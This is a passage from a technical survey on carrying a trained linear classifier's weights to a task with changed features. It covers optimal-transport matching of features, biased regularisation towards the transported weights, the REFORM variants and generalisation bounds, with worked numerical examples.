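Kernel mean embedding places a bump at every observed value and averages the bumps. The kernel $k(a,b)$ gives the height at $b$ of a bump centred at $a$; a common choice is the Gaussian $e^{-(a-b)^2/2h^2}$ with width $h$. With this kernel no information about the distribution is lost, so two marginals have the same embedding only if they are equal. The cost is the squared distance between the two averaged curves. If $x_{in}$ is the value of feature $n$ on item $i$ of the new batch, which has $N$ items, and $z_{jm}$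 is the value of feature $m$ on item $j$ of the old batch, which has $N'$, the cost works out as

$$Q_{nm}=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_{in},x_{jn})+\frac1{N'^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_{im},z_{jm})-\frac2{NN'}\sum_{i,j}k(x_{in},z_{jm}).$$

It is the average similarity within the new values, plus the average similarity within the old values, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups.

The other way estimates each feature's density and integrates the squared difference:

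$$\hat p_n(x)=\frac1{Nh}\sum_{i=1}^N\phi\Big(\frac{x-x_{in}}h\Big),\qquad Q_{nm}=\int\big(\hat p_n(x)-\hat p_m(x)\big)^2dx ,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\hat p_m$ is the estimate for the old feature. A small $h$ gives a ragged curve and a large one blurs the shape. Xu and colleagues set $h=1.05\,\sigma N^{-1/5}$ for Gaussian data with standard deviation $\sigma$, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation for 1,000 items.

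The density and embedding methods are nearly the same. The integral of the product of two Gaussian bumps of width $h$ is a Gaussian function of the distance between their centres. If both batches use the same $h$, the density cost therefore equals the embedding cost with a Gaussian kernel of width $\sqrt2\,h$, times the constant $1/(2h\sqrt\pi)$, so neither cost can distinguish anything that the other cannot.

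A marginal may contain little information about a feature, as in the e-mail data that Xu and colleagues use, where each of the 500 features records whether an e-mail contains a certain word. The marginal of a yes-or-no feature is a single number, the share of e-mails with the word, and the cost between a new word with share $p$ and an old word with share $q$ is a constant times $(p-q)^2$. The row and column sums of the plan fix the contributions of $p^2$ and $q^2$, so minimising the total cost means maximising the sum of the products $pq$, which pairs large shares with large ones. Without entropy, the plan therefore gives the most frequent new word the weights of the most frequent old word, the second most frequent those of the second, and so on. If a spam word and an office word swap ranks between the tasks, they also swap weights. Entropy softens this by mixing in the weights of other words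 with similar frequencies, but there is no particular reason for those words to resemble the new one.

### Matching items and features together

The methods so far describe features one at a time. Redko, Flamary and colleagues (2020), in *CO-Optimal Transport*, compare whole data sets and give the method neither a correspondence nor a description. If one knew which new item corresponds to which old item, comparing two features would be easy, because one could line up their values item by item. Knowing the features would make it easy to match the items in the same way. CO-Optimal Transport looks for both plans at once, $\pi$ over items and $T$ over features:

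$$\min_{\pi,\,T}\ \sum_{i,j,n,m}(x_{in}-z_{jm})^2\,\pi_{ij}\,T_{nm},$$

with fixed row and column sums for each plan. The algorithm starts by matching everything evenly with everything. It holds the item plan fixed and computes the feature cost

$$Q_{nm}=\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}(x_{in}-z_{jm})^2 ,$$

which is the average squared gap between the two features over the currently matched items. An ordinary transport problem with this cost gives a new $T$. The algorithm then holds $T$ fixed, solves for $\pi$ in the same way, and repeats. The loss never rises and the procedure stops after finitely many rounds, but it may stop short of the best pair of plans. Finding that pair exactly may be NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to do it for all data.

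The result depends on the starting item plan. If that plan is even, the first feature cost is a term for the new feature, plus a term for the old one, minus twice the product of their means. The first feature plan therefore matches features by their means alone. If the columns are standardised, all means are zero and the first cost gives no information about which features to match.

When the data have structure, the method can recover much of it. Redko and colleagues matched handwritten digits from two collections, MNIST with 784 pixels per image and USPS with 256, using 300 images of each digit. The matching placed 67 per cent of its mass on pairs of images of the same digit, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. The pixel plan also matched neighbouring pixels in one collection to neighbouring pixels in the other, although the algorithm had no information about pixel positions.

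Another adaptation test used pictures of ten kinds of object from three collections. One neural network turned each old picture into 4,096 numbers and another turned each new one into 1,024, so the two sets shared no features. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent over all nine pairs of collections.

| Method | Three labels per class | No target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Target labels only, nearest neighbours | 78.00 | not applicable |
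| Gromov-Wasserstein, the version for each setting | 84.65 | 11.42 |
| CO-Optimal Transport | 89.47 | 33.28 |

Gromov-Wasserstein is an older related method that compares the distances between items within each data set and so ignores the features. A handful of labels raised the result from 33 to 89 per cent. They were used to heavily penalise any match between an old picture and a labelled new picture of another class. Without them, the result varied from 17 to 43 per cent between pairs of collections.

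The accuracies above do not test transported weights. Redko and colleagues predict a new item's class by averaging the old labels along the item plan, and they use the feature plan only to find the item plan. Their method also needs the old items themselves. Using $T$ to carry a weight matrix would be a natural next step.

Fixed sums cause trouble here, as they did with the vanished feature in the last section. Tran, Janati and colleagues (2022), in *Unbalanced CO-Optimal Transport*, prove that if a share $r$ of the items and a share $s$ of the features are outliers, the balanced loss is at least $rs\,\Delta_0$, where $\Delta_0$ is the smallest cost of matching an outlier to a clean entry. One broken sensor with extreme readings can therefore make the loss arbitrarily large. Their version lets mass disappear for a penalty, so the loss levels off as the outliers move away. In weight transport,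 if the rows of the plan are not divided by their new sums, a new feature with no good match gets weights close to zero, which is also its prior under ordinary regularisation.

### What the matches cannot identify

The main weakness of marginal costs is that they cannot distinguish standardised Gaussian features. Standardising corrects for changes of unit, but Gaussian features differ only in mean and variance, so afterwards they all have the distribution $N(0,1)$. All true costs are then zero, and every admissible plan has the same total cost. The entropic plan spreads its mass evenly, which replaces all the weights of a class with their mean. With a very small $\varepsilon$, the plan follows sampling noise in the costs and the match is arbitrary. Marginal costs work better for skewed or lumpy features because standardising preserves the shape of their distributions.

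Sign reversal is a separate problem. If a feature's distribution is symmetric about zero, reversing its sign leaves its marginal unchanged. The true match still fits exactly, and transport carries the old weight across with the wrong sign. Reversing a skewed feature does change its marginal, so the true match fits less well and the plan may shift towards the wrong feature.

EMIT's feature descriptions record a reversal better, but a cost matrix and a non-negative plan cannot use the sign information. For example, if a feature's sign flips, its description changes from $(0.9,0)$ to $(-0.9,0)$, which is at squared distance 3.24 from its true partner. An unrelated old feature at $(0,0.8)$ is only 1.45 away, so the plan favors that match instead. CO-Optimal Transport behaves similarly when the reversed feature depends on others, because those other features determine how the items match, and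 the reversed column then differs from its partner.

Unlabelled data cannot always reveal the correspondence. If the features are independent standard normals, reordering them or flipping the signs of some leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so no amount of unlabelled data from the two periods can show that this has happened. Detecting it requires labels or knowledge of what the features mean.

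The table sets out which changes each source of costs can register.

| Source of the cost | Separates two features with equal marginals | Registers the reversal of a symmetric feature | Registers a change in how labels depend on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known meaning | If the meanings differ | No | No |
| EMIT | If they relate differently to shared features | If it relates to shared features | No |
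| Marginal distributions | No | No | No |
| CO-Optimal Transport | If they relate differently to other features | If it depends on other features | Only through target labels |

The last column matters most for reuse. When the usual part of speech of a word like "monitor" changes, its vector stays the same and its frequency may too, so the plan carries the old weight over unchanged. That weight then has to be corrected using the new labels.

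### When the features keep their names

When both tasks have the same features, the natural baseline is the identity map, which matches each feature to itself and leaves the old weights unchanged. Xu and colleagues instead use a transport plan learned from the features' marginal distributions. But drift makes a feature's marginal distribution a poor way to identify it.

Suppose two weather features, temperature in degrees and wind speed in kilometres per hour, have means of 5 and 10 in winter and 15 and 10 in summer, with a standard deviation of 3 throughout. The correct match shifts one mean by 10 and the other by 0, while swapping the two features shifts each by 5. The table gives the total cost of each match with the Gaussian kernel embedding.

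| Kernel width $h$ | Each feature to itself | The two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.426 | 0.442 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.739 |
| 20 | 0.221 | 0.115 |

At widths of 2 or more, the minimum-cost plan assigns the weights of winter wind speed to summer temperature. The optimisation is correct, but the cost does not distinguish a seasonal change in a feature from a change to a different feature.

A learned plan makes more sense when a feature's name no longer guarantees its content. Xu and colleagues include a set of face pictures in five head poses, with the 1,024 pixels as features. When the head turns, the pixel that used to show an eye may show a cheek, so the weight for the eye should move to a different pixel. A learned plan could in principle move it. Sensors plugged into the wrong sockets are a similar case. For temperature, pressure and wind speed from an unchanged station, matching features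 by name should be the default unless there is evidence that a learned plan does better.

Xu and colleagues compare their method with a classifier trained only on the new labels, four domain adaptation methods, and two reduced versions of their own method. One reduced version keeps the transported prior and the other has no prior. None of the comparisons uses the old weights as the prior without transporting them, so the gain that Xu and colleagues attribute to transport might come from having any prior at all.

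There is a middle way between the identity map and a free plan. *AvAtar* (2026) describes a common practice for feeding known matches into a transport problem, which is to discount their costs:

$$\tilde Q=(\mathbf 1-\beta H)\odot Q .$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones, $H$ has a 1 for each known match and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets the discount. When features keep their names, $H$ is the identity matrix. In the weather example, $\beta=0.5$ restores the correct match at all three kernel widths. The discount fails for standardised Gaussian features because scaling a zero cost leaves it at zero. Adding a fixed amount to the cost of every match between different names would work there too.

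### What small batches do to the costs

Part of the sampling error in estimated marginals does not affect a balanced plan. The embedding cost includes each value's similarity to itself, which is 1, and this inflates the two within-group averages. For a standard normal feature, a kernel width of 1 and two batches of 20 items, the expected cost of matching the feature to itself is 0.042 instead of 0, the same as for a true mean shift of nearly half a standard deviation. The inflation adds one term that depends only on the first feature and another that depends only on the second, and *Learning from samples* (2025) points out that adding such terms leaves the balanced plan unchanged. For the same reason, the balanced plan depends only on the third sum in the embedding cost, the similarity between the groups. If the plan may drop mass, the inflation can matter, since a small batch alone may cause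 a feature to lose its match.

The random part of the error does reorder matches. In the e-mail example, two unrelated words might occur in 10 and 11 per cent of messages in both periods. The plan without entropy swaps their weights whenever the two batches rank them differently. With 100 e-mails per batch, this happens 48 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. It happens 30 per cent of the time with about 1,550 e-mails, the size of the later batches in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and 2 per cent of the time with 10,000. A list of 500 words has many pairs that are closer in frequency than these two.

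The costs are estimated from all the items in a batch, of which only 1 per cent have labels in those experiments, so there is much more data for estimating them than for fitting a classifier. Short batches lose that advantage, and dividing the stream more finely to follow the drift makes every transport plan noisier.

### Reusing a plan as the data drift

When batches arrive in a long sequence, each new transport plan resembles the last, so computing it from scratch wastes information. *Efficient Transferable Optimal Transport via Min-Sliced Transport Plans* (Liu, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) studies how to reuse a solution across batches. The method matches two sets of points through a slicer, a function $f$ that assigns each point a single number. Sorting both sets by $f$ and pairing them in order gives a valid plan. Training adjusts $f$ to minimize that plan's transport cost in the original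 space. The plan only covers the points it was computed for, but $f$ applies to any points in the same space, so one can reuse it for the next batch.

Under their main theorem, which covers a smoothed version of the problem, some optimal slicer for the new pair of distributions lies close to the old optimal one if the two distributions move little enough. How little is enough depends on the distributions. When two very different slicers are almost equally good, a tiny drift can change which one is best.

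In a test with seven pairs of point sets in the plane, each a slight rotation and shrinking of the last, starting each new problem from the previous slicer gave a much lower initial cost than starting from random values. On unseen three-dimensional shapes of ten kinds, transport costs from a single slicer trained for all pairs of kinds had a correlation of 0.902 with the exact costs, compared with 0.947 for slicers trained separately for each pair and 0.719 for a random slicer. Liu and colleagues also bound the error of estimating the cost of a slicer's plan from many small random subsets of the data. Part of this bound shrinks only as the subsets grow, so taking more subsets does not reduce that part.

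All these plans match items, but the same method could in principle match features, because word vectors and EMIT descriptions are also points in a common space. A slicer trained on the 2013 and 2014 keywords could sort those of 2015. Stability is a better reason to do this than speed, since computing a plan between two keyword lists already takes little compute. With the slicer $f$ held fixed, a feature changes partner only when its own description or that of a close competitor changes, whereas recomputing the plan can change many nearly tied matches at once. Reusing a slicer would still not resolve ambiguities in the descriptions it sorts.

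## How does the transported classifier guide learning on the new task?

The new labels adjust the transported weights $W_0$ through biased regularisation:

$$\min_W\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(W^\top x_i,y_i)+\lambda\|W-W_0\|_F^2 .$$

A coefficient can leave its transported value, but only if the move lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

### The least-squares solution

Let $X$ have one row per labelled item and one column per feature, and let $Y$ hold the $+1$ and $-1$ targets. Ye and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also fit an intercept for each class, with no penalty on it. The best intercept always makes the average score equal the average target, so one can drop it by subtracting the column means from $X$ and $Y$. Call the results $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. With squared loss, setting the derivative to zero gives

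$$\tilde X^\top(\tilde XW-\tilde Y)+\lambda(W-W_0)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=(\tilde X^\top\tilde X+\lambda I)^{-1}(\tilde X^\top\tilde Y+\lambda W_0).$$

With 2,500 keywords this means inverting a 2,500 by 2,500 matrix. A standard identity turns the solution into

$$W=W_0+\tilde X^\top(\tilde X\tilde X^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}(\tilde Y-\tilde XW_0),$$

which needs only a 20 by 20 inverse for twenty labelled papers. The last factor holds the transported classifier's errors on those papers, and $\tilde X^\top$ spreads the errors over the keywords that vary among them. A keyword that occurs in none of the twenty has a column of zeros, so it keeps its transported weight exactly instead of falling to zero.

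For a single coefficient without an intercept, write $s=\sum_i x_i^2$ and let $\hat w=\sum_i x_iy_i/s$ be the least-squares estimate from the new labels alone. Then

$$w=\frac{s\,\hat w+\lambda w_0}{s+\lambda},$$

a weighted average of the estimate and the transported weight. Take the third weight from the earlier three-feature example, whose right value is 2 and whose transported value is 1.55. Suppose two labelled items have the value 1 for this feature and 0 for the others, with noisy target scores of 2.6 and 1.8. Then $s=2$ and $\hat w=2.2$.

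| $\lambda$ | Share of the new labels | Penalty towards 1.55 | Penalty towards 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.07 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.68 | 0.44 |
| very large | 0 | 1.55 | 0 |

Real items have several non-zero features, so a label corrects a combination of weights. In the same example, the transported weights are $(-0.55,0.5,1.55)$ and the correct ones are $(-1,0.5,2)$. The item $(1,2,0)$ should score 0 but scores 0.45. With $\lambda=1$ and this item as the only label, the solution moves the weights by $-0.45/(5+1)$ times the item, to $(-0.625,0.35,1.55)$, and the score falls to 0.075. The first weight improves, but the second, which was already correct, gets worse because one score is not enough to tell which weight caused the error. The third does not change because the item's third feature is zero. The total squared error of the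 weights falls only from 0.405 to 0.366.

### A prior, or a correction

A Gaussian model leads to the same objective. Suppose each target score is the true linear score plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the true weights scatter around $W_0$ with variance $\tau^2$ each. The most probable weights given the labels then minimise the objective above with

$$\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2 ,$$

the noise in the labels relative to the expected error of the transported weights. Kuzborskij and Orabona (2018), in *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses*, give the prior variance as $1/\lambda$. That is right for a summed loss and unit noise, but their formula averages the loss over $m$ examples, which makes the variance $\sigma^2/(m\lambda)$. The convention has practical consequences. With a summed loss and a fixed $\lambda$, the prior's share shrinks as labels accumulate. With an averaged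 loss and a fixed $\lambda$, it stays about the same however many labels arrive. Xu and colleagues average in their general formula and sum in their least-squares version.

The Gaussian model allows a different $\tau^2$ for each weight. A keyword on both lists keeps its own old weight, which is probably more reliable than an average of other words' weights, so it could have a larger $\lambda$. REFORM uses the same $\lambda$ for both kinds of weights.

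Biased regularisation also amounts to learning a correction. Substituting $V=W-W_0$ turns the objective into

$$\min_V\ \sum_i\ell\big(V^\top x_i+W_0^\top x_i,\;y_i\big)+\lambda\|V\|_F^2 ,$$

which is ordinary regularised training of $V$ on top of the old classifier's scores. With squared loss, $V$ is simply fitted to the old classifier's errors. Kuzborskij and Orabona point out that the old model now enters only through its scores, so any predictor will do, including a black box, and they also allow a weighted sum of several. A decision tree whose weights nobody can transport could score the mapped inputs, and a linear correction could then be added. They trace biased regularisation to a 2001 paper by Schölkopf and co-workers, three years before the language-processing use that Daumé credits.

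### Learning a scale and a sign

REFORM's adaptive-scale variant is meant for the changes of unit and sign that plain transport misses. Let $\bar W=d_2TW_{\text{old}}$ be the transported rows for the added features, and let $R$ hold one factor for each added feature and class. The prior becomes $R\odot\bar W$ for those rows, while shared features keep their old weights. Call the whole prior $W_0(R)$. The variant solves

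$$\min_{W,R}\ \|\tilde XW-\tilde Y\|_F^2+\lambda_1\|W-W_0(R)\|_F^2+\lambda_2\|R\|_F^2 .$$

It starts with every factor at 1 and alternates two closed-form steps. With $R$ fixed, $W$ is the least-squares solution given earlier. With $W$ fixed, each factor has its own one-variable problem, whose solution is

$$r=\frac{\lambda_1\bar w\,w}{\lambda_1\bar w^2+\lambda_2},$$

where $w$ is the current weight and $\bar w$ the transported one. If the labels have pushed $w$ across zero, $r$ turns negative and the prior changes sign with it.

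Suppose the right weight is $-0.5$, the new labels alone give exactly this weight with $s=2$, and $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$. The table shows $w$ when transport supplies the wrong sign and when it supplies the right weight.

| Round | Transported weight 0.5 | Transported weight −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (factor still 1) | −0.167 | −0.500 |
| 2 | −0.344 | −0.367 |
| 3 | −0.356 | −0.358 |
| Limit | −0.357 | −0.357 |

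The factor repairs the wrong sign, but it also spoils a perfect prior, and both columns end in the same place. The reason is in the algebra. Putting the best $r$ back into the two penalty terms leaves

$$\frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2}{\lambda_1\bar w^2+\lambda_2}\;w^2 ,$$

which pulls $w$ towards zero instead of towards $\bar w$. The transported weight's sign has dropped out. Only its size matters, since a feature with a large transported weight gets a weaker penalty. The problem is convex in $W$ and $R$ together and has a single solution, so starting the factors at 1 affects only the path towards it.

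Weights shrink most for keywords that appear in no labelled paper. Each round after the first multiplies such a weight by $\lambda_1\bar w^2/(\lambda_1\bar w^2+\lambda_2)$, which is 0.2 for $\bar w=0.5$ and unit penalties, so almost none of the transported weight is left after a few rounds. Stopping early preserves some of it. Penalising $\|R-\mathbf 1\|_F^2$, the squared distance of the factors from 1, would be a cleaner fix. The same algebra then gives a penalty on $(w-\bar w)^2$ that is weaker for large transported weights, and a keyword without labelled examples keeps its transported weight.

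### Refitting the plan along with the classifier

REFORM's learned-transformation variant leaves the factors out and lets the labels change the transport plan:

$$\min_{W,T}\ \|\tilde XW-\tilde Y\|_F^2+\lambda_1\|W-W_0(T)\|_F^2+\lambda_2\sum_{n,m}T_{nm}Q_{nm},$$

where $T$ must have the usual row and column sums and $W_0(T)$ is the prior that $T$ produces. The algorithm alternates again. With $T$ fixed, $W$ has its closed form. With $W$ fixed, and $W_{\text{new}}$ denoting its rows for the added features, $T$ minimises

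$$f(T)=\lambda_1\|W_{\text{new}}-d_2TW_{\text{old}}\|_F^2+\lambda_2\sum_{n,m}T_{nm}Q_{nm}.$$

In the earlier example, two old features with weights 2 and $-1$ had equal matching costs, so the entropic plan gave both new features the average, 0.5. Suppose the new labels have since moved the two weights to 0.8 and 0.2. A plan that takes 60 per cent of the first new feature's mass from the old weight 2, and 40 per cent from the old weight $-1$, produces these values without raising the matching cost. The penalty falls to zero, and the next step for $W$ can move the weights further apart, because the plan fixes only their sum and leaves the difference to the labels. The prior now includes every matrix that some plan can produce, instead of a single matrix, but higher-cost plans are penalised more. A large $\lambda_2$ restores the lowest-cost plan. A small one lets a few labels choose among thousands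 of matches, which risks fitting noise, although all classes must share one plan. The weights in the prior are still averages of old weights, so this variant cannot reverse a sign as the adaptive scale can.

The Sinkhorn iteration cannot solve the problem for $T$ directly. It relies on a similarity matrix $K$ that one computes once from the costs, because with a linear cost the price of moving mass from $m$ to $n$ is always $Q_{nm}$. The squared term changes that price. The derivative is

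$$\nabla f(T)=\lambda_2Q+2\lambda_1d_2\,(d_2TW_{\text{old}}-W_{\text{new}})W_{\text{old}}^\top ,$$

so the price of one match depends on everything else that the new feature receives, and $K$ would change with every change in $T$.

Ye and colleagues use a solver that Wang and Banerjee (2013), in *Bregman Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, developed for problems with awkward combinations of constraints. It keeps two copies of the plan. $T$ satisfies the row sums, $Z$ satisfies the column sums, and a matrix $U$ of multipliers builds up pressure wherever the copies disagree. The squared term enters only through its derivative at the current $T$. Each round does the following, entry by entry:

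$$\begin{aligned}T&\leftarrow Z^{\frac{\rho}{\rho+\rho_x}}\odot T^{\frac{\rho_x}{\rho+\rho_x}}\odot\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\nabla f(T)+U}{\rho+\rho_x}\Big),&&\text{then rescale each row to sum to }1/d_2,\\ Z&\leftarrow T\odot\exp(U/\rho),&&\text{then rescale each column to sum to }1/d_1,\\ U&\leftarrow U+\rho\,(T-Z).\end{aligned}$$

The constant $\rho$ sets how strongly the copies are pulled together. The constant $\rho_x$ limits how far $T$ can move in one round, and it must be large enough to outweigh the curvature of the squared term, or the steps can overshoot. Row and column rescaling take as little computation here as in Sinkhorn. On plain transport problems with 10,240 points on each side, Wang and Banerjee's solver took 118 seconds on a graphics processor, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 1,235 seconds on a server. Keyword lists are smaller, but REFORM solves a new problem after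 every update of $W$.

The solver also avoids the blurring that entropy causes, because its exponents keep each new plan close to the current plans and no fixed entropy term pulls the result towards an even spread. Hou and Toh (2026), in *A Logarithmic-dual-update Bregman ADMM for Optimal Transport*, prove that a close relative of the method reaches an exact minimum-cost plan. When several plans tie, it reaches the one closest to the starting plan in the entropy sense, provided the starting plan is valid and has no zero entries, and the penalty is large enough. Their proof covers only linear costs, so it applies to computing an unblurred plan beforehand but not to refitting that plan against $W$.

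### Using the unlabelled items

Distribution Adaptable Learning uses the unlabelled items in each batch through a graph. It connects two items if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, with an edge weight $a_{ij}=\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/\sigma_g^2)$, where $\sigma_g$ reflects the average distance between items. The penalty charges for score differences across edges:

$$\sum_{i<j}a_{ij}\,\|W^\top x_i-W^\top x_j\|^2=\operatorname{Tr}\big(W^\top X_{\text{all}}^\top\,G\,X_{\text{all}}W\big).$$

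Here $X_{\text{all}}$ has a row for every item, labelled or not. The matrix $G$ is the graph Laplacian, with each item's total edge weight on the diagonal and $-a_{ij}$ elsewhere. The penalty rests on the assumption that near neighbours usually belong to the same class, so a good classifier changes its scores in the sparse regions between clusters. With strength $\beta$ the closed form becomes

$$W=(\tilde X^\top\tilde X+\lambda I+\beta X_{\text{all}}^\top GX_{\text{all}})^{-1}(\tilde X^\top\tilde Y+\lambda W_0).$$

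The graph term appears only in the inverse, so for one coefficient it adds $\beta g$ to the denominator, with $g=\sum_{i<j}a_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2$, and nothing to the numerator. It therefore shrinks weights towards zero rather than towards $W_0$, most strongly for features that differ between neighbours. The sum also grows with the number of unlabelled items. Suppose a word differs across 100 edges of weight 0.5, so that $g=50$, and take Xu and colleagues' settings $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. If $s=1.4$, $\hat w=1$ and $w_0=0.6$, the weight is 0.83 without the graph and 0.27 with it. Because the graph shrinks weights unevenly, it can change the ranking of the classes, whereas shrinking all weights by the same factor could change the ranking only through the intercepts.

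The graph term also complicates the correction view, because writing $W=W_0+V$ produces a cross term between $W_0$ and $V$. The penalty therefore depends on more than the smoothness of the correction $V$. Xu and colleagues omit the cross term when they derive their risk bound.

They also give a version with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities. The solution has no closed form, so they use gradient descent, starting with a step size of 0.1 and halving it when progress slows. The objective is convex, so small enough steps lead to the best solution.

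### How strong should the penalty be?

For one coefficient with true value $w^*$, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\frac{s\sigma^2+\lambda^2(w_0-w^*)^2}{(s+\lambda)^2},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{(w_0-w^*)^2}.$$

This is the same Gaussian ratio, with the prior's actual error in place of its expected error. The best value does not depend on the number of labels when the loss is a sum. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) gives the matching result for training from scratch with $d$ coefficients: the best total penalty is $d\sigma^2/b$, where $b$ is the expected squared length of the true coefficient vector.

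If the transported weight is 1.55, the correct weight is 2 and the noise has standard deviation 0.5, the best $\lambda$ is about 1.2. For training from scratch on the same data, it is about 0.06, because zero is much farther from 2 than 1.55 is. Using the same default $\lambda$ for both methods can therefore put either one at a disadvantage.

In practice nobody knows the prior's error. Like Ye and colleagues, Xu and colleagues use default settings, in their case $\lambda=1$. The same default can make the transported weights important in one task and nearly irrelevant in another. A word that occurs in two of fifteen labelled e-mails has a centred sum of squares $s$ of 1.73, so the prior has a share of about 37 per cent, ignoring other words. With thirty labelled weather reports and standardised, uncorrelated features, $s$ is 30 and the prior's share is 3 per cent.

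Cross-validation, which trains on some of the labels and tests on the rest, is little help in choosing $\lambda$. Twenty labelled papers give only twenty test predictions, so an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of 11 points, which is likely to be larger than the difference in accuracy between most values of $\lambda$. An earlier transition, if one exists, would be a better guide. Someone who wants to carry a 2014 classifier to 2015 can choose $\lambda$ on the step from 2013 to 2014, where labels have since accumulated.

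The penalty used to train the old model also matters. Ye and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both tune it by cross-validation on the source task. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) proves that, for linear regression, this usually gives too weak a penalty for transfer. Under standard conditions, the best source penalty for transfer is strictly larger than the best one for the source task unless the tasks align perfectly, and it depends on how the tasks are related. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) finds a regime in which the best source penalty depends only on the source data, so one setting would serve every target. Both results concern tasks with the same features, and transporting the weights adds further errors.

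If $\lambda$ is zero and there are fewer labels than features, infinitely many weight matrices fit the labels. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the exact fit nearest to $W_0$, so the prior still affects the result unless the labelled items determine every coefficient. In the one-label example, this limit is $(-0.64,0.32,1.55)$, which scores the item at exactly 0 and still has the transported third weight. Training from scratch on that label gives three zero weights.

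At the other extreme, a very large $\lambda$ leaves the transported weights unchanged, but the free intercepts still adjust to the new labels. If the labelled sample has two papers per class but some classes are much more common in practice, the intercepts will be wrong for the real class frequencies.

### Starting at the transported weights and stopping early

One could instead drop the penalty, start gradient descent at $W_0$ and stop after a few steps. For one coefficient, each update $w\leftarrow w-\eta\sum_ix_i(wx_i-y_i)$ closes a fraction $\eta s$ of the remaining gap to $\hat w$. After $k$ steps, the new labels' share of the result is $1-(1-\eta s)^k$, compared with $s/(s+\lambda)$ under the penalty. For small $s$, these shares are approximately equal when $\lambda=1/(k\eta)$. The table compares ten steps of size 0.1 with $\lambda=1$.

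| $s$ | Share of the labels, penalty | Share of the labels, early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Both methods keep a weight at its transported value when no labelled item gives information about it. Early stopping moves away from the transported weights faster where the labels carry more information. Its result also depends on the step size and the stopping time, which are as hard to choose with few labels as $\lambda$ is.

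With the penalty towards $W_0$, the starting point affects only how long training takes. Without any penalty, gradient descent started at $W_0$ and run to convergence reaches the perfect fit nearest to $W_0$, which is also the limit of the penalised solution as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Starting at $W_0$ with an ordinary penalty towards zero and training to convergence gives the same model as training from scratch.

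## When does theory say that reuse beats training from scratch?

A classifier usually does better on its training labels than on new items. The difference between its risk and its empirical risk is the generalisation gap. Standard guarantees for ordinary regularised training bound the gap at order $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ labelled examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many labels. Kuzborskij and Orabona prove that a good enough prior improves the order to $1/N$, so halving the bound takes only twice as many.

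### Faster rates from a good prior

They measure a prior by its source risk on the target, $R_{\text{src}}=R(W_0)$, the expected loss of the old classifier on target items before any new label has adjusted it. Take one old classifier, a smooth loss and a fixed penalty strength. Their bound then holds with high probability and, leaving out constants, reduces to

$$R(W)-\hat R(W)\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{R_{\text{src}}}{N}}+\frac1N ,$$

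where $\hat R$ is the empirical risk. The table evaluates the right-hand side with every constant set to 1.

| Labels $N$ | $R_{\text{src}}=1$ | $R_{\text{src}}=0.1$ | $R_{\text{src}}=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.416 | 0.200 | 0.132 |
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

In the last column, going from 10 to 100 labels divides the bound by 6.6, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 divides it by only 3.8. The fast phase lasts until $N$ is about $1/R_{\text{src}}$. After that, the bound falls like $1/\sqrt N$ again, but from a lower starting point. If the loss counted mistakes, the old classifier would make one mistake per $1/R_{\text{src}}$ labels on average.

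When $R_{\text{src}}=0$ the gap vanishes, because the old classifier already minimizes the objective and the best correction is zero. Under squared loss this requires labels without noise. It is more plausible under the squared hinge loss, $\max(0,1-zy)^2$ for a score $z$ and a label $y=\pm1$, which is zero for any item with $zy\ge 1$. The squared loss of a linear classifier with $\pm1$ targets is rarely close to zero, even when most predictions are right. With $R_{\text{src}}=0.3$ the fast phase ends after about three labels.

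A small gap means that the training error is close to the true error, but the true error may still be above the best achievable. Kuzborskij and Orabona also give a weaker guarantee on the excess risk, which is how far the true error is above that of the best classifier a correction of limited size can reach. Their bound is of order $1/N$ when $R_{\text{src}}$ is practically zero, but for any fixed positive $R_{\text{src}}$ it falls only like $N^{-1/4}$.

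Ye and colleagues extend the gap result to several classes. Their theorem gives the order $1/\sqrt N$ in general and $1/N$ when the risk of $W_0$ on the target approaches zero. Xu and colleagues state a version with explicit constants for the transported classifier. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(W)\le\hat R(W)+\frac{2\sqrt2\,LC\Lambda}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{R_{\text{src}}}{\lambda}}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

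$L$ limits how steeply the loss can change with the scores, $C$ is the number of classes, $\Lambda$ is the length of the longest feature vector and $M$ is the largest possible loss. The last term does not depend on the prior, so this version keeps its $1/\sqrt N$ rate even when the prior is perfect. The transport plan matters only through $R_{\text{src}}$, and the inequality would also hold for a matrix of arbitrary numbers. Neither theorem guarantees that transport produces a small $R_{\text{src}}$.

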